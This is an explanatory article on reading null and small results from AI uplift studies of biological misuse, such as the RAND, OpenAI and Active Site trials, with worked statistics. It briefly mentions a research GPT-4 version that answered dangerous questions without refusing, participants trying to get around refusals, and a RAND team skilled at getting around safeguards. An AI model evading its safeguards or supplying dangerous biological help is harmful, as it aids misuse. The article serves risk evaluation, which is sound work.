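# Interpreting null and small effects from AI uplift studies

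## What an uplift study measures and how its result is stated

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give one group the model, withhold it from a comparable group, set both the same work and compare the results. Uplift is the improvement due to the model. Researchers have studied programming, legal work and customer service this way, usually to learn whether AI makes people more productive. They have also studied misuse, particularly whether large language models (LLMs) help people carry out dangerous work in biology. AI developers and governments draw on such studies when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Several of the best-known ones found no statistically significant uplift.

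For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. They define an uplift study as a randomised controlled trial, or something close to it, that compares people's performance with AI against what they would have done without it (the counterfactual). A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone, so it doesn't capture what happens when a person rephrases a question, follows up, catches the model's mistake, or loses time by believing a wrong answer. Paskov and colleagues also call the word "uplift" a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement.

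### Why the comparison group has the internet

A model's ability to describe a dangerous procedure does not by itself show that the model adds to the danger, because a search engine may lead to the same description. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) applies this reasoning in a trial of GPT-4. Testers had already shown that they could get biological information out of GPT-4, but nobody knew whether the model made that information easier to reach than it already was. So OpenAI gave half its participants the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. The researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, and without a comparison group they would have attributed all of it to the model.

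An uplift figure therefore depends on what the comparison group can use. A model that shows no uplift over the internet could still help a great deal where there is no internet, and almost any model would look worse against a comparison group with expert tutors. Paskov and colleagues found wide variation in what researchers give their comparison groups, from basic search to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on which older tools the comparison group keeps.

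Keeping AI out of the internet-only group takes some effort now that search engines show AI summaries. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who worked entirely on a computer (*in silico*). The researchers told the internet-only group to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out.

### One trial from assignment to score

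*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical work with biological materials.

Before the work began, the researchers publicly registered their primary outcome, the measure a study names as its main test. In this study, it was whether a person completed all three tasks in a core sequence. Naming it early matters because a trial produces dozens of measurements, some of which will look impressive by luck, and researchers who pick their main test afterwards can pick one of those.

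After all the participants had taken safety training and a four-hour course in using LLMs, an independent statistician ran a program that randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The program used numbers from a public source of randomness so that nobody could tamper with the assignment. Random assignment allows a causal conclusion because it makes the groups alike on average in talent, patience, prior knowledge and even traits that no one measured. A difference in results can then be explained only by the AI or by chance.

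The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques. The internet-only group had search engines, videos and read-only access to forums, and filters on the laptops and the network blocked AI tools. The AI group had the same resources plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Participants handed in their samples under coded names. Two couriers who did no scoring collected the samples and mixed those of the two groups, so the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging. The participants did know which group they were in, because a chatbot is easy to tell from a search engine. Paskov and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, because people who expect the AI to help may work differently.

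Each task had a fixed standard, which a sample met or failed. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not having completed the core sequence, because removing them could have made the groups less comparable. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group.

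Some studies score quality instead of counting completions. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the US research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had experts rate written plans on a nine-point scale. OpenAI had experts grade written answers out of ten. The result is then a difference between two average scores, but the statistical reasoning is the same.

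### The numbers, in an invented example

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task, 50 in an internet-only group and 50 in an AI group. 10 people in the internet-only group succeed (20%), compared with 15 in the AI group (30%).

The **risk ratio** is the success rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the internet-only group, here 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the AI group succeeded twice as often. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group and then takes the ratio of the results: (15/35) / (10/40) = 1.71. Unless the groups have the same success rate, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, and readers easily mistake one for the other. Zhang and colleagues describe their AI group as 4.16 times more accurate,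 but that figure is an odds ratio. The estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so it slightly more than tripled.

The **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. In that case, the same 25 people would have succeeded whichever group they were in, and chance alone put 15 of them in the AI group and 10 in the other. Of all the ways to divide these 100 people into two groups of 50, 17.8% put 15 or more of the 25 in the AI group, so the p-value is 0.18. This is a "one-sided" p-value because it counts only differences in the AI's favour. Also counting equally large differences in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.36.

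This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and Hong and colleagues used the one-sided version. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the invented result is not significant in either the one-sided or the two-sided test. With 25 successes in total, the split would need to be at least 18 to 7 to be significant in the two-sided test.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no effect, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.18 therefore does not mean there is an 18% chance that the AI has no effect. The calculation also assumes that participants were assigned to groups at random, that the internet-only group did not secretly use a chatbot, and that nobody chose the analysis after seeing the results.

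**Confidence interval.** A researcher can test other assumptions in the same way, for instance that the AI doubles the success rate. The effect sizes that such tests do not reject at the 5% level form the 95% confidence interval. For a risk ratio the usual shortcut works with logarithms. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would vary from one repetition to the next, is

√(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50) = 0.356.

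The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.292 to 1.103, which converts back to ratios of 0.75 and 3.01. So the data are compatible both with an AI that cuts the success rate by a quarter and with one that triples it.

If researchers repeated the study many times and every assumption held, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect, but they can't know whether any particular interval does. Saying that there is a 95% probability that the effect lies in a given range requires a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, an explicit assumption about which effects were plausible before the study.

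Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real effect of a given size exists. Suppose that the AI truly raises success from 20% to 30%. With 50 people per group and a two-sided test, power is about 21% by the standard approximation and somewhat lower with Fisher's exact test, so roughly four in five such studies would miss the effect. Raising the power to 80% would take nearly 300 people per group. If the AI instead raised success from 20% to 50%, 50 people per group would give a power of almost 90%. Because power depends on the size of the effect, a claim that a study was "well powered" is meaningful only if it states that size. Greenland and colleagues stress that power is a tool for planning. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible.

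### Three statements that are easy to confuse

The statement "no significant difference was found" is true of the invented example. It means that the p-value exceeded a threshold, an outcome researchers call a null result. The AI group still had five more successes, so the statement does not mean that the groups performed alike.

*"The effect is small"* is a claim about size, and the invented example doesn't support it. The best single estimate is a 50% increase, and the interval extends to a tripling. Greenland and colleagues warn that in a small study even large effects can be "drowned in noise". To support the claim, a study needs a narrow interval close to 1. With 5,000 people in each group, 1,000 successes on the internet alone and 1,050 with AI, the risk ratio would be 1.05 and the interval 0.97 to 1.13. That result would also be non-significant, but it would be good evidence that any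 uplift is modest. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.02 and 1.08, and the difference would be significant even though the estimated increase was still 5%.

The claim "there is no effect" means that the true risk ratio is exactly 1, which no study of finite size can establish. Suppose that 12 of 50 people succeed in each group. The risk ratio is 1, and the p-value is also 1, the highest possible. But the confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 2.01, so an AI that doubles the success rate remains compatible with the data. The closest claim that a study can support is "no effect larger than X". To test it, researchers choose X in advance and use an equivalence test.

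Trained readers confuse these statements too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret such results. Misreadings were common in every group, including people who teach research methods. Replacing the p-value with an estimate and its confidence interval prevented some errors, but error rates stayed high.

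### The main studies

| Study | Year | Who took part | Number of people | Models | Headline result (AI group against internet-only group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 2024 | Researchers playing attackers, in teams | 12 main teams of three, plus 3 extra teams | Two unnamed LLMs of summer 2023 | −0.22 points on a 9-point scale; p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Biology experts and students | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy on a 10-point scale: +0.88 (experts), +0.25 (students); not significant |
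| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 2026 | Novices in a wet lab | 153 | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 4 of 77 against 5 of 76; risk ratio 0.79 (95% CI 0.24–2.62); one-sided p = 0.759 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Novices working *in silico* | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% CI 2.63–6.87); accuracy over 17% against about 5% |

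## Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Medical researchers often call a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the word because it suggests that the researchers have shown the treatments to be equally good, when usually they have only failed to show a difference.

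One example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients to detect a difference large enough to matter, but they recruited only 100. If that difference existed, they had a 5% chance of getting a significant result, the same as if the treatments were identical. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

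People can make the same mistake with a whole series of studies. Researchers ran 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase. Only five found a significant benefit, but the pooled trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. According to Altman and Bland, the many non-significant results delayed recognition of streptokinase's value for a long time. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant on its own, but combining them with a standard formula gives a p-value of 0.01. Counting how many uplift studies reached significance is therefore a poor way to learn whether AI gives uplift.

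The misreading is still common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect.

### Five people per group

Suppose ten novices attempt a laboratory task, five with AI and five with only the internet. Four in the AI group succeed, compared with one in the internet-only group. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, and in 26 of them the AI group includes at least four of the five people who succeeded. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is therefore 26/252, or about 0.10. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result is "not significant" even though the AI group succeeded four times as often.

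With groups this small, only three results would be significant in the AI's favour: 4 successes against 0, 5 against 0, and 5 against 1. If the AI truly raised the success rate from 20% to 80%, the chance of getting one of those results would be 38%, so a study of this size would miss even an effect that large more often than not.

### A test for "no uplift of concern"

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains the usual way to test for "no effect larger than X". Before the study, researchers set X at the smallest effect that matters. They then check whether the data contradict two assumptions, first that the true effect is an increase of at least X, and then that it is a decrease of at least X. If the data contradict both, the researchers can treat any effect as too small to matter.

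Drug testing has long worked this way. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, cite the standard for bioequivalence, under which a new version of a drug counts as equivalent to the reference drug if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

For safety, only increases matter. Nobody needs protection from a model that makes attackers less competent, so researchers can skip the lower limit and test the upper one alone, an option that Lakens also describes. Medicine has a close counterpart in the non-inferiority trial, in which researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Applied to uplift, the rule is that **a study supports "no uplift of concern" only if the upper end of its confidence interval lies below the smallest effect that matters.**

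Choosing that effect is a separate problem. If the effect were a 10-percentage-point increase in the success rate, four invented studies would come out as follows.

| Study | 95% confidence interval (percentage points) | Significant difference? | Excludes an uplift of 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 to +5 | No | Yes |
| B | +1 to +7 | Yes | Yes |
| C | −15 to +25 | No | No |
| D | +3 to +22 | Yes | No |

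A headline would describe both A and C as "no significant uplift", but only A is reassuring. B is also more reassuring than C, even though B found a significant uplift and C did not. Lakens calls a result like C "undetermined" because the data support neither the presence nor the absence of an effect.

Ruling out small effects requires many participants. Suppose that 20% of people succeed with the internet alone and that the AI makes no difference. A study needs about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 20 percentage points. It needs about 250 to rule out 10 points and about 1,000 to rule out 5.

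### Who has to prove what

Uplift studies are usually designed as what medicine calls superiority trials. Researchers start by assuming that the AI makes no difference and reject that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. This is sensible for a new drug, because the manufacturer has to prove that the drug works. But when the question is whether a product is dangerous, the same assumption puts the burden of proof on people who suspect harm, and a study too small to detect harm leaves the assumption in place.

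Treating a large p-value as proof that two treatments are equivalent would create a bad incentive. *Letter regarding "Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs"*, by a veterinary researcher, points out that anyone who wanted to reach that conclusion should then collect as little data as possible.

Some regulators have reversed the starting assumption. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* covers field studies of pesticides for which earlier, simpler tests have not excluded a risk. These studies assume that the pesticide harms bees unless the data show otherwise. One reason for the change is that people often took non-significant results to mean that a pesticide had no effects. Ecologists have discussed the same reversal for genetically modified crops. *The use of statistical tools in field testing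 of putative effects* describes the equivalence test as a "proof of safety", which requires anyone who wants to demonstrate safety to run large, careful experiments.

Altman and Bland make a similar distinction. They think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether a lack of evidence can justify not acting on a possible threat to public health.

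Reversing the burden of proof also creates a problem, because no affordable study can meet a limit that is strict enough. Excluding an uplift of 5 points in the example above would take about 2,000 people, and the Active Site trial, which involved eight weeks of laboratory work, had 153. How reasonable it is to demand proof of safety therefore depends on the limit.

Readers can apply the rule to a finished study even if it didn't use the stricter design, because the confidence interval is the same whichever assumption the researchers started from.

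### The RAND exercise

The RAND study by Mouton and colleagues tested whether LLMs helped people plan a biological attack. Its 12 main teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model the researchers called LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

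Four experts scored the biology of the written plans and four others scored the operation, from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. A plan with two 3s got a 3, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 got 2.2. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52.

Mouton and colleagues reported p-values without confidence intervals, but they published every team's score, and the intervals follow from those.

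| Comparison with the four internet-only teams | Difference in average viability | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight AI teams | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.25 to +0.80 |
| Four teams with LLM A | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| Four teams with LLM B | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |

For the two models together, the study excludes an average increase of more than about 0.8 points, or about 1.0 when teams are compared only within each scenario. On the experts' scale, a 3 meant significant flaws that required substantial revision and a 5 meant several modest flaws. The result is therefore evidence against an improvement of a full step or more on that scale, but not against an improvement of half a step.

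For LLM A alone, the evidence is much weaker. The data are compatible with an increase of two points, which would lift the average plan from 3.5 to 5.5. On the operational score, the teams with LLM A matched the internet-only team in one scenario and beat it in the other three, with an average gain of 0.88 points (p = 0.14). As the researchers noted, chance might explain this gain, but the interval runs from about −0.5 to +2.3, so the data don't exclude a large operational benefit.

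The intervals are wide because there were few teams and they differed greatly. The researchers added three extra teams to one scenario. Two had little experience of either biology or LLMs, and the third was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. Three teams therefore worked on that scenario with LLM B, and they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The 5.24 was the highest score in the exercise, but that team started late and its plan skipped the experts' formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team did well mainly because its members read the academic literature carefully. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than access to an LLM.

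They also wrote that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. But an *observed* difference had to reach about 1.0 to be significant, given how much the scores varied. If the *true* effect had been 1.0, the observed difference would have fallen short of that, and not been significant, about half the time.

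A more sensitive study would need about 50 teams in each group, or 300 people in all, to have an 80% chance of excluding an increase of half a standard deviation, which is about 0.45 points in these scores. This estimate uses the formula that Lakens gives, adapted to test only the upper limit.

The report's strongest conclusion is that planning a biological attack lay "beyond the capability frontier" of the LLMs available in summer 2023. The intervals alone can't support that, but the researchers also relied on the chat logs, in which they saw no critical information that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage. Near the end, they write more cautiously that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They add that they did not measure how far beyond the frontier the task lay, and that they tested neither laboratory work nor models without safeguards. Walsh (2024),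 writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that two plans can be equally unlikely to succeed for quite different reasons, so similar scores may hide a difference in what the teams got right.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study tested laboratory work rather than planning. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Each worked separately on a common three-day procedure, chosen for its safety, and those who failed could try again. The researchers tested the samples for the intended product.

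| Outcome | AI group | Internet-only group | One-sided p-value | Difference and 95% confidence interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 | +40 (−16 to +73) |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | +20 (−31 to +60) |
| Product confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.50 | +20 (−32 to +60) |

The p-values and intervals follow from the published counts. On the first attempt, the study could exclude only an increase of more than 73 percentage points, which nobody would seriously dispute. A different outcome would hardly have helped, because the interval would have reached an increase of 43 points even if nobody in either group had succeeded.

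Romero-Severson and colleagues described the pilot as consistent with uplift but too small for statistical significance, not as a null result. They also said that the task was too easy to complete without AI, which adding participants would not have fixed. If most people in the internet-only group succeed, the AI group has little room to do better. Experts had also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the internet-only results may overstate what people can do with the internet alone.

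They argue more broadly that researchers should not build uplift studies around hypothesis tests at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and a detailed record of where participants go wrong is more useful than a single test result. In their preliminary work, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model mostly avoided that problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

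Such observations can explain how a model helps or hinders someone, but they can't show how often, and judging risk requires both. The researchers' own rule of thumb for sample size also implies larger studies. They suggest dividing 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means an AI group of at least 100.

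### When a null result is informative

A null result can still be informative. The RAND exercise found no significant difference, but it produced evidence against a large average benefit from the two models together, and readers who had expected one should revise their view. The Los Alamos pilot's result was also non-significant, but it gives them almost no reason to do so.

*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each result, it calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the hypotheses of an effect and no effect predict the data. On average the evidence for no effect was strong, but it varied widely between trials, and larger trials generally provided more of it.

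Sample size matters in the same way when nobody succeeds. *Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three": if an event never happens in *n* trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n*. With no successes among 300 people, the upper end of the interval would be about 1%. None of the eight main AI teams in the RAND exercise wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory, but with so few teams, a true success rate of up to 31% remains plausible.

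Greenland and colleagues warn that high statistical power does not by itself make a null result informative. Suppose a study has 90% power to detect an uplift of 10 percentage points and finds an uplift of 5.9 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.056. The result is non-significant, but it does not rule out a 10-point uplift, because the confidence interval runs from −0.2 to +12.0. The data fit an uplift of 10 points better than they fit no uplift, because 5.9 is closer to 10 than to 0.

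Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for flaws in how the researchers ran the study. Careless work tends to hide differences, which counts against the researchers' claim in a superiority trial but can produce the reassuring answer in a test for "no uplift of concern". If participants in the internet-only group secretly use a chatbot, or those in the AI group barely use theirs, the two groups will perform alike however much the model could have helped.

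## How a correction for multiple tests made a positive result non-significant

The RAND exercise and the Los Alamos pilot had too few participants to detect anything but large effects. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had the same weakness, but the choice of statistical test also affected its result. People with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers on average. OpenAI reported that no difference was statistically significant, but acknowledged in a footnote that one simple test of the difference in accuracy would have given a significant result.

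The trial is out of date as a measurement of what AI can do. OpenAI published it in January 2024. The standard model was equivalent to gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023, and had no web browsing or data-analysis tools. The statistical dispute still matters because most uplift studies measure many outcomes at once.

### The trial

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to the AI group and half to the internet-only group. In the AI group, students used the standard model, while experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

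Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task covered a different process and a different agent, so no one could combine the answers into a plan. Every participant did all five tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

The study used five measures. Expert graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it contained all the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the practical details those steps require) and innovation, without knowing which answers came from people with GPT-4. The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty.

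Walsh pointed out that someone who missed an early step but got everything else right could receive an accuracy score about as low as someone who got nothing right. This is reasonable for a process in which each step depends on the one before. But it also means that a single mistake can change a score a lot, which makes scores more erratic and a real difference harder to detect.

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and it raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI cautioned that completeness might have risen partly because model-written answers are longer, since people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low in all groups, and GPT-4 did not noticeably change how long the tasks took or how difficult participants found them.

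The experts' larger gain does not show that expertise helps people use a model, because the two cohorts had different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI observed that people with the standard version spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

### How Bonferroni's correction works

When there is no real effect, a test at the 0.05 level still gives a significant result about one time in 20, so a researcher who runs enough tests will probably get one. *Multiple significance tests* (*BMJ*, 1995) describes a demonstration in which researchers randomly divided the records of 1,073 past heart patients into two imaginary "treatment" groups. Survival did not differ overall, but among the patients with the most severe disease, survival was significantly better in one group than in the other, and it would have been easy to think of a medical explanation.

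The Bonferroni correction limits false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value has to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. If the AI has no effect on any outcome, the chance that any of the five tests is significant is at most 5%.

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, making 50 tests in total. The description of the method does not say what number OpenAI divided the significance threshold by. Fifty is the natural reading, but a correction for the accuracy results alone would use ten, or five within a single cohort. The table shows how much each choice would reduce the chance of detecting a true uplift of 0.7 standard deviations in a study with 25 people per group.

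| Number of tests | Corrected threshold | Chance of at least one false positive without correction | Observed difference needed (in standard errors) | Power of each test with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 1.68 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 23% | 2.41 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 40% | 2.68 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 92% | 3.27 | 23% |

With a correction for 50 tests, an observed difference has to be almost twice as large to count as significant, and each test misses a substantial real effect about three times in four. Restoring 80% power would take about 65 people per group instead of 26.

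The false-positive figures in the table assume that the tests are independent. OpenAI's tests were correlated, because the same people produced all the scores, and someone who writes an accurate answer is also likely to write a complete one. This correlation makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than the table shows. Bonferroni's correction doesn't adjust for this, so it is stricter than necessary and misses more real differences.

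Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that the correction makes the interpretation of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. In OpenAI's study, the same accuracy scores could be significant or not depending on whether the researchers also timed the participants.

*The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* describes a less severe correction, Holm's method, which controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's but has more power. It first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If that p-value passes, it compares the next smallest with a slightly looser threshold, and so on until one fails. Holm's method would not have made any of OpenAI's results significant, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, and none of OpenAI's p-values passed that threshold.

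### Footnote C

OpenAI reported that the differences in accuracy were not significant. It added in footnote C that if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, and therefore had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote includes no p-value. The statement in the main text covers both cohorts, so "this difference" could mean the experts' gain or a gain for everyone combined.

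Walsh summarised the dispute by writing that the results would have been significant without the correction. The footnote supports a narrower claim, because the analysis it describes both omits the correction and replaces the separate tests of each task with one test of the total score. It doesn't show whether the difference on any single task would have been significant without a correction.

Testing the total score can make a large difference on its own, because good and bad luck on separate tasks partly cancel out when the scores are added. Suppose the AI group leads by 1.2 standard errors on each of five tasks. Each one-sided p-value is then about 0.12, which is not significant even without a correction. But if the correlation between scores on any two tasks is 0.3, the lead in the total score is 1.8 standard errors, and its one-sided p-value is about 0.04.

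If the footnote refers to the experts, it also lets us roughly estimate the uncertainty in their result. To pass a one-sided test, the 0.88-point difference had to be at least 1.68 standard errors above zero, so the standard error was at most about 0.52. The 95% confidence interval could therefore have been as wide as −0.2 to +1.9 points. It can include zero because a 95% interval corresponds to a two-sided test. OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". That is a claim about the upper end of the interval, and an upper end near 1.9 points on a ten-point scale would not support it.

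### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wrote a critique after seeing news reports that treated the study as reassuring. He argued that Bonferroni's correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers run many tests with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. He thought OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious hypothesis, that access to an LLM makes people more accurate. In his view, the researchers had made a significant result non-significant by applying an unnecessary correction, probably by accident. This is the reverse of p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

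This argument is strong if total accuracy was the main outcome from the start, but OpenAI listed five measures without naming a primary outcome. Accuracy is the most natural choice, though it is easier to call it obvious once the result is known. If completeness had produced the significant total, someone could have argued that the study was mainly about practical detail. A fair compromise would be to correct for the totals that could have been chosen. Five measures in two cohorts give ten totals and a threshold of 0.005, much looser than 0.001. The footnote doesn't give the p-value, so readers can't tell whether total accuracy would have met this threshold.

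*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) supports part of Marcus's case. Rubin argues that the need for a correction depends on the conclusion. A researcher who concludes that the AI improved *at least one* of 50 outcomes needs a correction, because each of the 50 tests was a chance to be wrong. No correction is needed when a researcher uses a single test to reach a conclusion about a single outcome, regardless of how many other tests are in the same report. Many researchers nevertheless correct their thresholds and then interpret each result separately. Rubin cites a review of 109 psychology articles that used corrections, and all 109 did this.

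OpenAI's statement that none of the differences was significant can be read as 50 separate conclusions, and Rubin's criticism applies to that reading. But OpenAI also described the trial as a possible "tripwire", an early warning that a model needs closer study. If a significant result on any of the 50 outcomes triggers the warning, the conclusion is of the "at least one" kind. Without a correction, a model with no effect would trigger the warning 92% of the time if the tests were independent, and less often, but still too often, if they were correlated. A correction makes sense for that kind of tripwire, though a single test of total accuracy, chosen in advance, would work better.

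Marcus also looked at the direction of the results. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. The chance of five coin flips all landing tails is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so he considered the result significant even by this crude measure.

But unlike coin flips, these results are not independent, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few exceptionally good researchers in the AI group, they would have improved its results on every task. To show how much this matters, the next table gives the probability of such agreement if GPT-4 had no effect, assuming that differences between the groups follow a bell curve. The last column covers a count that Marcus quoted from a colleague, in which nine of the ten accuracy comparisons across both cohorts favoured GPT-4.

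| Correlation between tasks | All five expert tasks favour the AI group | At least nine of ten tasks favour the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin flips) | 1 in 32 | 1 in 93 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 |

A correlation of 0.3 would be normal for similar questions put to the same people, and it is enough to raise the probability from 1 in 32 to 1 in 10. Marcus also applied the argument only to the cohort with the clearer result. The count of nine in ten is better evidence because the experts and students were different people, but it is also weaker than it looks.

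Counting directions also ignores the size of each difference. Adding up each person's five scores and comparing the totals solves both problems, because each person is counted once and larger gains count for more. The test in footnote C does this, and it is better evidence for Marcus's position than the coin flips.

### What a cut-off score leaves out

An average score can rise because terrible answers became mediocre, which would matter little for safety. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. Only a 10 meant that someone had completed a task, but the researchers thought scores close to 10 were also concerning.

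On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus called this a fourfold increase in the chance of success and was shocked that OpenAI had not drawn attention to it. The risk ratio is 4, but only five people reached the cut-off. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus also singled out this task after seeing the results for all five tasks, and corrections for multiple tests are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

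The counts are so uninformative partly because a cut-off discards most of what the graders recorded. If GPT-4 had raised every expert's score from 4 to 7, the number of people at 8 or above would not have changed, whereas raising one person's score from 7 to 8 would have increased it. If scores follow a bell curve and about 10% of people reach the cut-off, a study that counts passes needs about three times as many people to detect a small shift in scores as one that compares averages.

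Marcus made a similar criticism and called the cut-off of 8 arbitrary. OpenAI had tried other cut-offs. At 9 and 10, so few people passed that the comparison was useless for all but one task. At 7 and 8, more experts passed with GPT-4 than without it. The researchers also counted the tasks each person passed. The difference between the groups in this count was not significant, although OpenAI described the effect as moderately large. Reducing scores to pass or fail loses information, which could explain why the difference in total accuracy was significant before correction and the difference in this count was not. Or much of the improvement may have been below the cut-off, where it would be less worrying.

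### Matching the test to the question

The competing analyses answer different questions.

| Question | Suitable analysis | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-4 improve accuracy overall? | One test of total accuracy, chosen in advance, without a correction | Significant, according to footnote C, but with no sign that the test was chosen in advance |
| Did GPT-4 improve at least one of the 50 outcomes? | All 50 tests, with a correction | No significant difference |
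| Did more people reach a worrying score? | A count above a cut-off fixed in advance | More experts did, but the difference was not significant |
| How large is the uplift in accuracy? | The average difference with its confidence interval | +0.88 points for experts and +0.25 for students |

Decisions about safety depend mostly on the last question, and no correction can answer it.

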